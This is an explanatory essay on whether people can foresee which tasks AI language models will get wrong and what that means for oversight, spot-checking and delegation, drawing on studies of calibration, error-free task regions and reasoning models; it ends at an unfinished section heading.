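# What Follows for Human Oversight, Spot-Checking and Delegation If People Cannot Foresee Where AI Systems Err

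## What makes an AI system's errors unpredictable to people

People give a growing share of written, clerical and technical work to AI systems, especially large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Anyone who relies on one of these systems needs to know which tasks it will get wrong as well as how often it errs, because an error rate alone doesn't help them decide which tasks to do themselves or what to check. According to one argument about AI reliability, people lack this knowledge about capable systems, which makes human oversight, spot-checking and delegation much less useful. The argument covers only unintended mistakes, since deliberate deception by an AI system raises separate questions.

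### Error rate and error location

Suppose two systems each make 50 errors in 1,000 tasks. One, the clustered system, makes all 50 within a group of 100 tasks that its user can recognise in advance, such as invoices in a foreign currency. The other, the scattered system, makes errors that may occur in any of the 1,000 tasks.

The user of the clustered system does the 100 foreign invoices by hand and leaves the other 900 to the system. If she makes no mistakes herself, she ends up with no errors, and she never needs to find out which 50 of the 100 the system would have got wrong. The user of the scattered system has no similar group of invoices to set aside. If he checks 100 outputs at random, he will find 5 errors on average and leave 45. After 900 random checks, about 5 errors remain on average and the chance that he has caught all 50 is below half a percent, so he has to check all 1,000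 to be sure of an error-free result.

Both systems have an *error rate* of 5%, meaning that 5% of their outputs on a stated set of tasks are wrong. They differ in *error location*, which is the specific tasks they get wrong. Standard tests of AI systems mostly report the rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails randomly just as often. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools.

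Some systems fall between the two cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more on a combination of both. For the last two, neither factor gives a simple way to predict failures. A passenger who knows that a car's failures depend on fog can choose when to travel, but a passenger in one of the last two cars can only decide whether 62.5% is good enough.

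Many safeguards against human error rely on knowing when or where mistakes are likely. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because long stretches at the same task produce mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that people also tend to err at the edge of what they know. One calculus mistake makes another likely, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. The essay argues that LLM errors neither cluster by topic nor come with an admission of ignorance, so a model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It offers no measurements and may well overstate how evenly errors are spread across topics, but it plainly states the intuition for why AI errors are hard to predict.

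### Unpredictable to whom?

An error that surprises one observer may be routine to another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. Fix a family of predictors *F*, limited by a budget of data, memory or computing power. The unpredictability *Q* of a system is the lowest expected penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)], with the minimum taken over all predictors *p̂* in *F*.

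Here *v* is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), *p̂* is the forecast probability of success, and *S* is a penalty such as the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Adding predictors to the family can lower *Q* but never raise it.

In the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents attempted navigation tasks, the same agents were more predictable when the forecaster had more information. Forecasts based on the average success rate of all agents together had a Brier score of 0.248, where lower is better. Forecasts based on each agent's own average scored 0.176, and a statistical model that used the agent's identity and three features of the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, scored 0.154.

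Four predictors of an AI system's errors matter for oversight. The *user* can see the task at hand and draw on past experience with the system. The *developer* has far more test results but may know little about the user's tasks, and does not always publish information that would help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no figure for how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. A *statistical model trained on past errors* can detect patterns too complex for a person to keep in mind, and can run before the AI system does, but it needs task-by-task results to learn from. The *system itself* can give a confidence figure with each answer.

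The claim that users cannot foresee errors is much weaker than the claim that errors cannot be predicted at all. If one of the other three predictors does well, users can be given its forecast.

### Random errors and errors with an unknown pattern

Some errors cannot be predicted because they happen by chance. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time and each attempt is random. The best possible forecast is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and more data will not improve it. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents do succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. A person may still detect such errors afterwards by running the task several times and comparing the answers.

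Other errors follow a rule that people have not discovered. In a study for an explainable AI research programme, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted such rules in AIs that played a combat game. One rule made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. The AI's play would look erratic to anyone who did not know the rule, but a participant who had worked it out could avoid the failure by luring the enemy out of that quadrant.

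The scattered system might fail by chance, or it might fail on the same 50 tasks every time for reasons its user cannot see. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives one explanation for the second possibility, which is that the person and the machine may use different features. Two patients can look identical to a doctor but differ in the features the machine uses, so the doctor cannot tell why its advice was wrong for only one of them.

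Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people learn error patterns from experience. Online workers sorted objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting the advice when it was right, lost 16 cents for accepting it when it was wrong, and earned nothing for overriding it. They saw the result after every round. When Marvin erred only on one type of object, such as small circles, workers' choices improved with practice, even in conditions where Marvin was sometimes right about that type. In another condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects of one type and 15% of all the others, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed near half.

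That last result is less damning than it looks. Under these payoffs, accepting advice pays only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the description, so accepting its advice on those objects earned an average of only one cent per round, and a worker who always overrode it there gave up very little. However, the game also made Marvin's errors easier to learn than they would be in most real work, because it had only a few visible features and gave immediate feedback.

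### Calibration and discrimination

The probabilities that a predictor attaches to its outputs can be judged on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely they match the actual success rate. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

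A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which answers to check. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and attaches "80%" to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but a reviewer who uses the scores to pick 100 answers can expect to find 20 errors, the same as if she had picked at random. If the model instead attached 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but the reviewer could sort the answers by score and find all 200 errors at the bottom.

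A score can also have both properties. For the clustered system, a score of 50% on the foreign invoices and 100% on everything else is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.97, if ties count as half. A flat 95% on every invoice is also perfectly calibrated over the whole thousand, but it hides that half the foreign ones are wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration holds only relative to a distribution of tasks, and that a score calibrated over the whole can be badly off on any part of it.

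Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ranking property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that calibration flags a model's errors so that they no longer look like its right answers, but this requires discrimination, as their own example of a model with a constant confidence of 0.7 shows.

Good calibration figures are therefore weak evidence that anyone can locate errors. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of extracting confidence from a model and found calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically. Yet one of the three had more than double the resolution of the model's verbal statements. Resolution measures how far a score separates likelier successes from likelier failures.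 The comparison is rough because the pooled figures rest on different questions for each signal. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, while discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks.

The timing of a confidence score also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) elicited confidence from models before and after they answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 before answering, which is chance level, and 0.791 afterwards. A score given after answering can direct a reviewer to doubtful answers, but it comes too late for a user deciding what to delegate, unless the user would lose almost nothing from a failed attempt.

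### The argument in six premises

The argument also uses the term *safe operating region* for a set of tasks, recognisable before use, on which either errors are rarer than a stated tolerance or the person using the output reliably notices them. The 900 domestic invoices are such a region for the clustered system. The strict form of the argument, which follows, sets the tolerance at zero.

1. No recognisable set of tasks is free of unnoticed error.
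2. Greater capability does not restore such a set.
3. People misjudge where errors fall.
4. Targeted review, meaning review aimed at the tasks that look hard, therefore loses its advantage over uniform review, in which every output has the same chance of a check.
5. Checking must therefore approach exhaustive, and this costs much of what the system was supposed to save.
6. No other signal, from the system itself or from a separate predictor, fills the gap.

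If people cannot foresee where an AI system will err, they should treat every unchecked output as carrying the system's average risk of error. They should delegate only where they can accept that risk, or where checking every output takes clearly less effort than doing the work themselves. They should not rely on checking the cases that seem difficult as a safeguard.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the source for the first two, but it tested models only up to GPT-4, so the second may no longer hold for newer systems even if the first does. Whether the first holds also depends on how many errors a user can tolerate. Someone who can accept one error in a thousand needs only a region with an error rate that low. The third may be true of newcomers but false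 of people who get quick feedback on a simple pattern, as Marvin's partners did.

The step to the fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks look hard and contain 40 errors, while the other 800 contain 10. Neither group is free of error, which fits the first premise, but a careful reviewer who checks the 200 hard-looking outputs finds 40 of the 50 errors, while 200 random checks would find 10 on average. Targeted review loses its advantage only if a task's apparent difficulty is almost unrelated to whether its output is wrong, and that does not follow from the absence of an error-free region.

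The fifth premise depends on how much effort it takes to check an answer compared with producing it. When answers take hours to produce and seconds to confirm, people can check every one and keep most of the gain from delegating. The fifth premise also depends on the sixth, because a good enough signal from elsewhere would make exhaustive checking unnecessary. The evidence on such signals is mixed. Yona and colleagues put most published AUROC values for factual question answering between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its errors down to 5%. That is a large loss if the withheld answers are discarded, but a smaller one if they go to a reviewer, who can approve the right ones and correct the rest. In that case people would not need to check everything, even if they were as poor at foreseeing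 errors as the third premise claims.

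## Whether there are tasks on which errors can be ruled out in advance

According to the first premise, people cannot identify, before they use a system, a set of tasks on which its mistakes will not hurt them. A set of tasks can be safe in this sense in two ways, and some sets are safe in only one of them.

### Rare errors and noticed errors

Let *R* be a set of tasks that a user can recognise before handing them over, and let *t* be the highest rate of harmful error she will tolerate. *R* is a safe operating region if it meets at least one of these conditions:

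- Errors are rare: P(output is wrong | task is in *R*) ≤ *t*.
- Unnoticed errors are rare: P(output is wrong and the user accepts it | task is in *R*) ≤ *t*.

Let *e* be the error rate on *R* and *d* the detection rate, the probability that a person who examines a wrong output notices the error. If the user examines every output, the second probability, that an output is wrong and the user accepts it, is *e*(1 − *d*). Suppose a system gets 20% of anagrams wrong, but a user who compares the letters catches 99.5% of the wrong answers. Only 0.1% of the outputs are then both wrong and accepted, so anagrams are a safe region at a tolerance of one in a thousand, even though a fifth of the answers are useless. Suppose instead that the system gets only 1% of tax questions wrong, but the user catches a tenth of those errors. She accepts a wrong answer 0.9% of the time, and tax questions fail both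 conditions.

If errors are rare in a region of tasks, unnoticed errors are rare there too. Such a region is more useful than one where only unnoticed errors are rare, because the user can leave the outputs unread. If she relies on noticing errors, she has to check every output and redo whatever is wrong. The region where she can rely on this also differs from user to user, since a chemist and a first-year student will catch different mistakes in the same answer about chemistry.

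The size of a safe region, like unpredictability, depends on who makes the forecast. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a program that forecasts a language model's chance of success on each task before the model attempts it. The method rejects the tasks with the lowest forecasts until the error rate on the rest falls below a tolerance. The remaining tasks form the "predictably valid" region, and its size is their share of all the tasks. In the best-known study of whether safe regions exist, the forecaster knew little more than how hard a task seems to people.

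### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

In that study, Zhou and colleagues tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. The models came out between 2020 and 2023, so all are now several generations old. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback.

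Each model answered questions of five kinds, in 15 phrasings per question.

| Kind of task | What the model had to do | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city |
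| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit a text, such as a list of a patient's drugs | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

To put the five kinds of task on one scale, the researchers ran a survey, S1, in which people recruited online judged how hard the questions were. For each kind of task, they chose the measure of difficulty that best matched these judgments and converted it to a score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail. For example, adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "efe" scores about 18.

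Automatic rules then classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an admission of ignorance or text that does not answer the question. In a second survey, S2, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. A *supervision error* occurs when a participant marks an incorrect output as correct.

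All the models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, but they also failed on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model's success rate falls steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest. Difficulty then predicts success very well, but no level of difficulty has an error rate below 10%. A safe region exists only if the model succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails only beyond it. Zhou and colleagues measure how close a model comes to this pattern and call the result *difficulty concordance*. On average across the five kinds of task, the further-trained models were correct more often than the raw ones but were less concordant.

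Three of the five kinds of task had at least a partial exception to the paper's conclusion that errors are not improbable at any level of difficulty, so that conclusion is too strong for its data. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, which comes close to a region where errors are rare. In S2, people seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check. On the other tasks they often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard.

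A model can also keep a set of tasks free of wrong answers by declining to answer when it would be wrong. But avoidant answers, common among the early GPT models, had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced many of them. Avoidance also did not rise with difficulty as errors did. Losing the avoidant answers mattered less than it might seem, because much of the early avoidance was text that missed the question. When the later models did avoid a question, they were more likely to admit that they did not know. Researchers have since trained models specifically to decline.

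Zhou and colleagues also looked for a phrasing that would make a model dependable. The further-trained models were less sensitive to phrasing, but some variation remained at every level of difficulty, and some phrasings that helped with hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

The paper lists several limitations. Most participants were not experts, and an expert would presumably catch more errors. It was not known how often people use each of the 15 phrasings in practice, and the study left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Using non-experts also affects the difficulty scale. The three locality questions printed as examples all score above 91, meaning that more than nine in ten people would be expected to fail them. If the rest are similar, failures on the "easiest" locality questions are little evidence about tasks that people find easy.

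In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Hand-picked examples like these can refute a claim that models make no errors on easy anagrams, but they cannot show whether the error rate is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

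### Newer models on simple tasks

Low error rates are difficult to measure because tests contain errors too. Developers usually stop using a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, because they assume the remaining failures come from faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand each one that any model appeared to get wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys and discarded ambiguous or contradictory questions, including 26 of the 300 grade-school arithmetic problems they sampled from GSM8K.

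The assumption was partly right. Faulty questions accounted for about 90% of the apparent errors on the three simplest arithmetic sets and about half of those on GSM8K, but only 5% on high-school mathematics and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Real failures remained on nearly every set. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

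The best model overall, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning effort, made no errors on ten of the 15 cleaned sets. It got 2 of 274 questions wrong on GSM8K and 5 of 195 on the pronoun test. The paper stresses the failures, but the ten sets without errors matter at least as much for the first premise, because they are candidates for tasks on which errors can be ruled out in advance. The models tested were those of January 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

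Faulty tests are still a problem in 2026. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they examined to faults in the benchmarks. A published failure rate of a few percent may therefore include very few real failures. However, the physics problems are far harder than GSM8K, so this result does not show that current models have stopped failing on simple tasks.

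Researchers can avoid faulty answer keys by using tasks whose answers a program can compute, and then testing every case. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, did this for a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. He looked for what he calls the *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which the model makes no errors. In multiplication the horizon was 126. The model gave the right product for every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. On other tasks the horizon was very short. The model misjudged whether the five-digit string 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s, and it accepted an 11-character string of brackets as balanced, although a string of odd length cannot be balanced.

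Sato presents these results mainly as a warning, but the multiplication result is also a counterexample to the strict first premise. There are 15,876 ordered pairs of numbers up to 126, a user can recognise them at a glance, and the model multiplied all of them correctly. However, the result holds for one prompt, which told the model to answer with only the integer. When Sato tried five prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, its horizon varied between 26 and 43. The region is also of little practical use, since a model that calls a calculator may have no such limit, although Sato points out that it might not call it for small numbers. He also found, though only in informal attempts, that GPT-5.2 often misjudged brackets in the web interface with reasoning switched on.

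Sato's results for the Qwen2.5 family bear on the second premise, that greater capability does not restore a safe region. The 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one on products up to 99 × 99 (79.3% against 75.9%), but its horizon was shorter, at 15 against 20. From 7 billion parameters upwards, the horizon grew with each larger model, from 22 to 26, 33 and 42. Sato's explanation is that small models recall memorised products, so their errors can fall anywhere, while larger models carry out something like long multiplication and err mostly on large products with many carries. If he is right, greater capability can create a safe region on tasks where the model learns a general procedure.

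### What it takes to certify a region

Most tasks have too many possible cases to test them all, so anyone who wants to certify a region has to rely on a sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 error-free trials.

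By this standard, perfect scores on small tests prove little. The largest set on which o1 made no errors had 273 questions, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 1.1%. The smallest had 100, for a bound of 3%. Both bounds are too low if someone picks the error-free sets after seeing the results. A model that errs on 1% of questions has a 37% chance of answering 100 without a mistake, so a person who tries enough categories of task will find some that look safe by luck. Any category found this way needs to be tested again on a fresh sample.

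To be likely to pass the test, a system also has to be much more reliable than the tolerance requires. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half of what the user would accept, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 30,000. If the tester plans to allow one error, the test needs about 4,700 trials to reach the same bound.

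These numbers assume that the trials are independent and graded correctly. Fifteen phrasings of one question are not 15 independent trials. Testers cannot certify an error rate of one in a thousand using a benchmark with faults in several percent of its questions, like the original GSM8K. Certifying that unnoticed errors are rare also requires, for each trial, a typical user to judge the output and someone else who knows the right answer.

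Grading 3,000 outputs takes almost no work if a program can do it, but it takes 500 hours if an expert needs ten minutes for each. Someone with only 1,000 invoices would have to check three times as many outputs to certify the system as to check every invoice. Certification by hand makes sense only for people who will use the system on many more tasks than the test requires, or who can share the grading with others doing the same work.

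Even then, the certificate may not last. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on applying written rules, such as whether an applicant is eligible or an insurance claim is covered. When it repeated the tests six weeks later with the same prompt and software, GPT-5.4 rose from 96.6% to 100% on one test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 89.7% to 98.5% on another. Both models improved, but a decline would void a certificate with just as little warning.

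A change in the user's work can also void a certificate. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) lists what would have to stay fixed, including the mix of tasks, the format of inputs and outputs, the kind of user, the reference documents available to the model and the standard for accepting an answer. By the paper's definition, reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different setting from reviewing contracts from several, so a certificate for the first would not cover the second.

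### Regions that human difficulty does not show

Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard they seem to people and by how the question is phrased. A model might err at every level of human difficulty but make no errors on tasks that share some other feature, just as a self-driving car's failures might depend only on fog. There is good evidence that some errors follow features other than difficulty. Vendrow and colleagues found three models that, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. In word problems that ended in a division, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a result that was already a whole number. It did so 20% of the time when the right answer was prime, though few people would think a prime result makes a division harder.

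A user who knows about these patterns can avoid the affected questions. This does not rule out errors on the remaining tasks, so the user still has to test them.

*Confidently Wrong* reports tests from March 2026 in which the models made errors on rules with chains of exceptions but never declared an ineligible applicant eligible or accepted a claim that the policy did not cover. Every approval was therefore right, and a reviewer could have checked only the refusals. This pattern helps with choosing which outputs to check but not which tasks to delegate, because the user does not know the verdict in advance. The same models scored 100% on rules about English-language requirements, a type of task that a user could recognise in advance. But that test had only 43 scenarios, so the error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

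A simple task format alone did not make errors rare in one study. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests with simple formal requirements, such as a blog post of at least 400 words. OpenAI's GPT-5 met the requirements in 95.9% of the 541 original requests. The researchers then wrote groups of ten closely related versions of each request, by rewording it, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail such as the word count. A model got credit only if it succeeded on all ten. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, and it was the most reliable of the 46 models tested. If it had failed on each version independently at the original rate, it would have passed only about 66% of the groups, which suggests that the failures cluster on certain requests.

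Requests like these can still form a safe region, because a short program can count the words and reject every post that is too short. That brings the detection rate for this kind of error close to 100%, whatever the model's error rate. The same is true of any task where an automatic check covers everything the user cares about, and for those tasks the first premise is false. But few checks cover everything. A word counter will pass a 400-word post full of bad advice about sleep, and a program's tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

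Arbuzov and colleagues make a broader case for safe regions. They accept that no finite set of fixes can guarantee reliability on every possible task, but they argue that within one fixed use, such as reviewing a certain kind of contract, failures fall into a small number of recurring types that developers can find and fix one by one. They cite earlier work in which two types accounted for 86% of failures on a set of short programming problems. They assume that the list of types is limited, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked how many new types appear as failures accumulate within one fixed use. By their estimate, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many observed failures if the rate of discovery closely follows their formula, so the rare types will probably remain undiscovered for a long time.

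Someone can also know the types of failure without knowing which tasks will fail. One of the two types of programming failure is AssertionError, which in tests of this kind usually means that the program ran but gave a wrong result. A developer who knows that most failures are of this type still has to run the tests to find out which programs are wrong.

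## Human difficulty as a guide to errors in larger and reasoning models

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested failed more often on questions that people expected to be harder. If this correlation disappears as models become more capable, people lose their most natural guide to where a system will err. If it persists, the second premise may still be true, but much less follows from it.

Most of those models answered straight away. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This training consists largely of rewarding chains that reach the known answer to a problem. Longer chains use more *test-time compute*, the computation a model does while answering rather than during training.

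### Exam questions with known human error rates

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on 339 mathematics questions from Korea's university entrance exam. They had the percentage of examinees who got each question wrong, based on national cohorts of hundreds of thousands of students. This is a much firmer measure of human difficulty than the survey judgments that Zhou and colleagues used.

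The models, many of them from 2025, answered both with a prompt that asked for only the final answer and with the ability to reason at length, which was enabled through a setting, a different prompt or a separately trained version of the same model. Reasoning raised accuracy sharply, from 8.8% to 93.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 13.3% to 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Park and colleagues averaged the accuracy on each question over all the models and calculated how much of the variation the students' error rate explains. It explains 27% without extended reasoning and 18% with it, which suggests that reasoning weakens human difficulty as a guide. But the paper also gives pooled accuracy for three tiers of difficulty, and the corresponding error rates look different:

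| Tier | Students who got the question wrong | Questions | Model errors without extended reasoning | Model errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–50% | 148 | 54.3% | 17.0% |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 67.5% | 30.3% |
| Hard | 76–100% | 78 | 74.7% | 41.4% |

Without extended reasoning, models were 1.4 times as likely to get a hard question wrong as an easy one, and with it they were 2.4 times as likely. The gap in error rates also grew slightly, from 20 to 24 percentage points.

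The explained variation probably fell because other features of the questions came to matter more. In a separate analysis with five features, the share of variation explained only by question length rose from 4% to 9% when the models reasoned. The share explained only by the students' error rate also rose, from 8% to 11%.

The pooled figures provide little evidence about the best models because weaker models make most of the errors. The easy tier also includes questions that up to half of the students got wrong, so it is not very easy. The main experiments leave out the exam's simplest questions because they have no published error rates. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning models still make mistakes on trivial tasks.

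### Three patterns of error

To compare individual models, Park and colleagues fitted a straight line for each one:

model's error rate = *a* + *b* × students' error rate.

A model that failed each question as often as the students did would have a slope *b* of 1 and an intercept *a* of 0. The paper describes three regimes.

| Regime | Slope | Intercept | Typical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Fairly flat | High | Weak models that answer at once |
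| Human-aligned | Near 1 | Positive | Weak models that reason, and strong models that answer at once |
| Below cohort | Under 0.4 | Negative | Strong models that reason |

Reasoning raised the slope of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, from 0.44 to 0.88. It lowered GPT-5.1's slope from 0.74 to 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.81 to 0.32. So reasoning appears to make errors follow human difficulty more closely in a weak model and less closely in a strong one.

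The published intercepts are less trustworthy than the slopes. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview with reasoning, the paper lists a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8. That line would predict an error rate below zero on every question, which is impossible for a least-squares fit to real error rates.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, provide some independent evidence that human difficulty is a poor guide to the errors of weak models. They asked small models to predict the output of 20 short programs, each in five versions ranging from the original code to heavily disguised code, and compared the results with those of 50 computer science students. The difficulty of the tasks for students correlated at 0.30 to 0.47 with the results of the reasoning models, but hardly at all with those of the other models. However, none of the other models got even a quarter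 of the answers right in any version, so they had little room to do worse on the hard tasks.

### Slope and relative risk

Errors can stay just as predictable when the slope becomes flatter. Suppose students get 20% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones wrong, while a model gets 0.2% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones wrong. The slope of the model's error rate against the students' is 1.8/70, or about 0.03, which is almost flat. Yet the model is ten times as likely to fail on a hard question as on an easy one. On 5,000 questions of each kind, it makes 10 easy errors and 100 hard ones, so a careful reviewer who checks only the hard half finds 91% of the errors.

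A model that errs exactly as often as the students would have a slope of 1, but it would be only 4.5 times as likely to err on hard questions as on easy ones. The same reviewer would find 82% of its errors.

The slope depends on the difference between two error rates, while *relative risk* is their ratio. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors as the old one at every level of difficulty, its slope is a tenth of the old one's, but its relative risk is the same. A low slope may therefore mean only that the model makes few errors. Explained variation can also be low for this reason. Difficulty explains less than 1% of the variation in which answers are wrong for the model with error rates of 0.2% and 2%, compared with about half for the model that errs like the students.

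The amount of work needed to find each error does change. A reviewer has to check 50 hard answers from the better model to find one mistake, whereas nine out of ten hard answers from the other model are wrong.

The results for strong models fit this account. GPT-5.1 with reasoning got 6.8% of the questions wrong, and because a least-squares line passes through the average, this is also its expected error rate on a question of average difficulty. With a slope of 0.14, the expected rate is 3.3% on a question that is 25 percentage points easier than average for students, and 10.3%, about three times as high, on one that is 25 points harder. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 4.4% and 20.4%. These figures are rough, since they assume that the scores and slopes come from the same runs, but they show that risk can differ greatly between easy and hard questions even when the slope is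 in the flattest regime.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, made too few errors to show whether they track human difficulty. At its highest setting, it got 99.4% of the 339 questions right, which leaves about two errors. Both would fall in the hard tier only 56% of the time if hard questions were ten times as risky as all the others, and about 5% of the time if difficulty made no difference. The model's slope of 0.01 is therefore not evidence that its errors are unrelated to human difficulty. To find out, researchers would need a much larger set of questions, or harder ones.

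### Errors that reasoning adds

Reasoning sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, which Park and colleagues call "overthinking". They looked at the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, and counted those that a model usually answered correctly without extended reasoning but usually got wrong with it. There were 11 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On one question whose answer is 4, GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at its low reasoning setting, but with more reasoning it gave 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts.

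For the two Qwen models, the reasoning condition used a separately trained version. When the researchers kept the same trained model and changed only the prompt, both counts fell to 3. That comparison is also imperfect, because a model that has to answer at once has fewer right answers to lose. On any of these counts, the added errors are few compared with the gains, since the pooled error rate on easy questions fell from 54% to 17%. But the added errors show that reasoning does not simply extend a model's success to harder questions while preserving all its correct answers on easy ones.

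In the Qwen3-VL family, making a model larger helped more on easier questions, while letting it reason helped more on harder ones. Of the 23 questions that at least 93% of students got wrong, the 32-billion-parameter model solved none when it had to answer immediately, while the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version solved 9.

If capability can grow in different ways, two models with the same score might fail on different questions. Park and colleagues propose a measure of this called difficulty-aligned reasoning gain. They calculate how many percentage points reasoning takes off the share of hard questions on which a model does worse than the students, then subtract the same figure for easy questions. Across 22 model families, this measure has a correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy. Among five models that score between 86% and 99%, it ranges from −4.0 for GPT-5 to +18.0 for GPT-5.1.

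The paper concludes that models with the same score can distribute their failures in opposite ways. Its measure supports this only indirectly, because it describes what reasoning changed, not which errors remain. Suppose two models, once they reason, both do worse than the students on 10% of hard questions and 5% of easy ones. If the first started at 90% and 60%, it scores +25 (a drop of 80 points on hard questions minus a drop of 55 on easy ones). If the second started at 90% on both, it scores −5. Their scores are 30 points apart, although their remaining failures are split in the same way. A user could better judge whether difficulty is a good guide to a model's errors from its error rate at each level of difficulty.

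### Stories, puzzles and videos

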